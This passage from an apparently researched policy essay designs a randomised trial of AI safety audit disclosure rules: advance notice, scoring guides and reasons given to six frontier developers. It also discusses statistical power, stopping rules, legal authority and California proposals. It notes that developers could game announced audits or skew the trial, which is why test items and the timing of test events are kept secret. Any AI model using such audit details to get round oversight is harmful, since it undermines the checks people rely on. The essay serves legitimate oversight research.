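Ordinary polls don't answer these questions. Jefferson Public Radio cites a Carnegie Endowment survey in which roughly three in four Californians wanted the government to require tests of advanced AI, but they might still distrust a particular test report, or trust a bad one. People paid to read a summary in a survey experiment may read it more carefully than they would read the news, and such experiments can't show how disclosure affects a developer's compliance.

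### A two-year trial at six developers

A trial of compliance could test three kinds of opacity towards the developer at once. The overseer would choose eight safety controls that keep logs at each of six developers, and vary these features:

| Feature | Open version | Closed version |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of dates | The developer learns the audit week a month ahead | The developer knows only that an audit will happen within six months |
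| Test criteria | The developer receives the scoring guide | The developer has only the legal standard |
| Reasons | The auditor explains the evidence and answers objections | The auditor gives the verdict and names any requirement breached |

Three features, each either open or closed, make eight combinations. At each developer, a separate random draw would assign each combination to six of the 48 controls. Every developer would therefore have the same mix of rules, with each feature open for 24 controls and closed for the other 24.

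Some facts should stay open to everyone, including the legal standard, the deadline for repairs and how to appeal. Test items should stay secret from all developers. A developer that appeals a decision on a control would need the full reasons, which would move that control from the closed version to the open one. The analysis should still count the control as closed. Developers will appeal mostly where they have something to dispute, so reclassifying those controls would make the two groups less comparable.

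The main outcome should be how often staff follow the procedure in unannounced weeks, as recorded in the logs, rather than the audit results. Results from harmless test events and surveys of staff trust would be secondary outcomes.

The trial would begin with six months of ordinary logs, followed by four audits over two years. Developers would receive no reasons until after their first audit, so the main analysis should cover only the 18 months after that audit.

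If compliance varies between controls by a standard deviation of 6 points, after adjustment for the company and its earlier record, the standard error of each feature's estimated effect is 6 × √(1/24 + 1/24), or about 1.7 points. Each of the three main tests, one per feature, should use a threshold of 1.7% to keep the overall chance of a false positive below 5%. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5.6 points. It could easily miss a smaller effect, or fail to show whether reasons matter more when dates are secret.

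#### When to stop

An auditor who finds a dangerous fault should immediately tell the developer everything needed to repair it, whichever version of the rules applies and without waiting for statistical evidence.

A slow decline in compliance is harder to detect. Someone who checks for one every month for two years with an ordinary 5% test has roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm. "Anytime-valid" methods keep the false-alarm rate fixed however often the data are checked, and *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) develops them for trials whose participants join at different times. An independent board could use such a method each month and end any version of the rules that seemed to lower compliance by more than 5 points. The board should accept a false-alarm rate above the usual 5%, because stopping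 too late could reduce safety, whereas stopping too early only loses information.

#### Registering the analysis

Before the draw, the overseer should register the main outcome, the comparisons and the rules for excluding data. With three features and three outcomes, it could run nine tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 37%. An overseer who could choose among the tests afterwards could therefore probably find a result to report.

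If the overseer published the whole plan, developers would know what to game. The overseer could publish the main outcome but keep the timing of the test events secret, releasing only a hash of it. When the trial ended, the overseer could reveal the timing, and outsiders could use the hash to check that nobody had changed it.

### Laws that start at different times

Researchers often learn about a policy's effects when it starts in some places before others. Illinois will require audits from 2028, while California and New York have frontier AI laws without that requirement, so comparing these states might seem easier than running a trial.

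Comparing states works for restaurants because a restaurant in Chicago follows Illinois rules and one in Los Angeles follows California's. But the same few AI developers fall under all three laws. A developer that improves its monitoring for an Illinois audit will probably use the improved system everywhere, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

*Which Policy Works, and Where?* (Austin, Karim and colleagues, 2026) assumes for such comparisons that places don't affect each other and that nobody responds to a policy before it starts. Developers may break the second assumption too, since Cooley advises them to prepare well before their first Illinois audit.

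Laws that take effect at the same time can also differ in content. Austin and colleagues give the example of two Canadian provinces that introduced tax credits for graduates in 2007. Saskatchewan's was initially refundable and worth up to $20,000, while Manitoba's was nonrefundable and worth up to $25,000, so their average describes neither policy. The AI laws also differ in more than disclosure. If developers behaved better after 2028, the cause could be the audits themselves rather than how openly auditors conducted them.

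The Illinois law offers one slightly better comparison. A company that passes the revenue threshold after the law takes effect has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below the threshold. However, few frontier developers are likely to be near it, and a company that crosses it is growing, which may itself change the company's safety practices.

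### Developers that know they are in a trial

People sometimes behave differently because researchers are studying them. *Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) describes experiments at the Hawthorne Works near Chicago, where almost any change in lighting briefly raised productivity. Researchers still dispute whether being studied was the cause. The AI trial partly guards against this by running for two years and leaving the first audit period out of the main analysis. If a developer took extra care with all its controls, the effect would also mostly cancel out in the comparison, though it could leave less room for openness to make a difference.

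Deliberate manipulation is a bigger worry. Abramowicz and colleagues warn that businesses may behave strategically or report misleading data to influence the final policy. They consider this less likely when many businesses take part, because each has little effect on the result. With six developers, each supplies a sixth of the data. A company that dislikes surprise audits could take special care of the controls subject to announced audits, so that announced audits appear to work better. The overseer should therefore repeat the analysis six times, leaving out a different developer each time, and distrust any conclusion that depends on one company.

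Voluntary contracts create another bias if developers can choose their own rules. Abramowicz and colleagues compare volunteers for policy experiments to cancer patients who volunteer for an unproven drug and may be sicker than average. Developers that volunteer for a disclosure trial could be unusually trustworthy. A contract can at least require a developer to accept its random assignment before seeing it, with no right to swap a control afterwards. Only compulsion would bring in a developer that refuses to take part. A 1991 US law set a precedent by authorising the Department of Labor to require randomly chosen recipients of unemployment benefits to join a job-search programme.

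### Withholding information for the sake of an experiment

*Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017), by ACUS, the federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, warns that randomised rules may treat similar firms unequally, distort markets or give some people less protection than others. Giving every developer the same mix of rules largely removes the unfairness between competitors. It doesn't protect members of the public, who never agreed to the trial and could be harmed if a developer neglects a control.

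According to *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, researchers who introduce something mainly to measure its effect can justify making some participants wait only if they are genuinely uncertain that it works. Disclosing audit dates or test criteria meets this condition, since either could plausibly help or harm. Withholding the reasons for decisions is harder to defend, because existing studies give some support to explaining them and little to staying silent. Developers under the closed version in the trial above are therefore still told which requirement they breached, and they should receive the full reasons when the trial ends.

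### Who could run the trial

A US federal agency might need explicit permission from Congress to test rules experimentally. The Securities and Exchange Commission planned a two-year pilot that would have randomly assigned certain stocks to different trading-fee rules. Stock exchanges sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the pilot down in 2020. The court later summarised its ruling as saying that the agency had no authority to adopt a "one-off" regulation merely to find out whether a problem deserved regulation (D.C. Circuit, 2025). One judge thought agencies could run experimental pilots without specific permission, but wanted the agency to explain why there was a problem and how the rule would help, according to *Court vacates SEC’s NMS transaction fee pilot* (Sherry, 2020).

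The ruling concerned one agency's powers and doesn't settle what a state could do, but it suggests that randomly ordering the start dates of a rule the overseer has already justified may be legally safer than adopting rules purely as a test.

California could become a good place for a trial. In November 2026, a panel advising Governor Newsom recommended licensing auditors and considering whether state officials, instead of AI companies, should choose which auditor does each evaluation, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Officials with that power could assign disclosure rules at random, if the law allowed it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that auditors would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, which would let the state check the trial's data. These proposals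 aren't binding and need legislation.

No regulator, developer or evaluator appears to have proposed or begun a randomised trial of audit disclosure rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend eight next steps, including pilots of advanced audit methods and funding for studies of audit quality, but none is such a trial. Abramowicz and colleagues made a general case for randomising laws in 2011 and suggested, among other applications, an experimental repeal of Sarbanes-Oxley, the law that created the PCAOB.

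An evaluator and one willing developer could start a comparison without new legislation. With eight controls, four open and four closed, a perfect result would have a two-sided p-value of 0.029. The finding would apply only to that company, and the evaluator might struggle to make the developer keep to the random assignment. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Someone who doesn't depend on the developer for access should therefore make and record the assignment.
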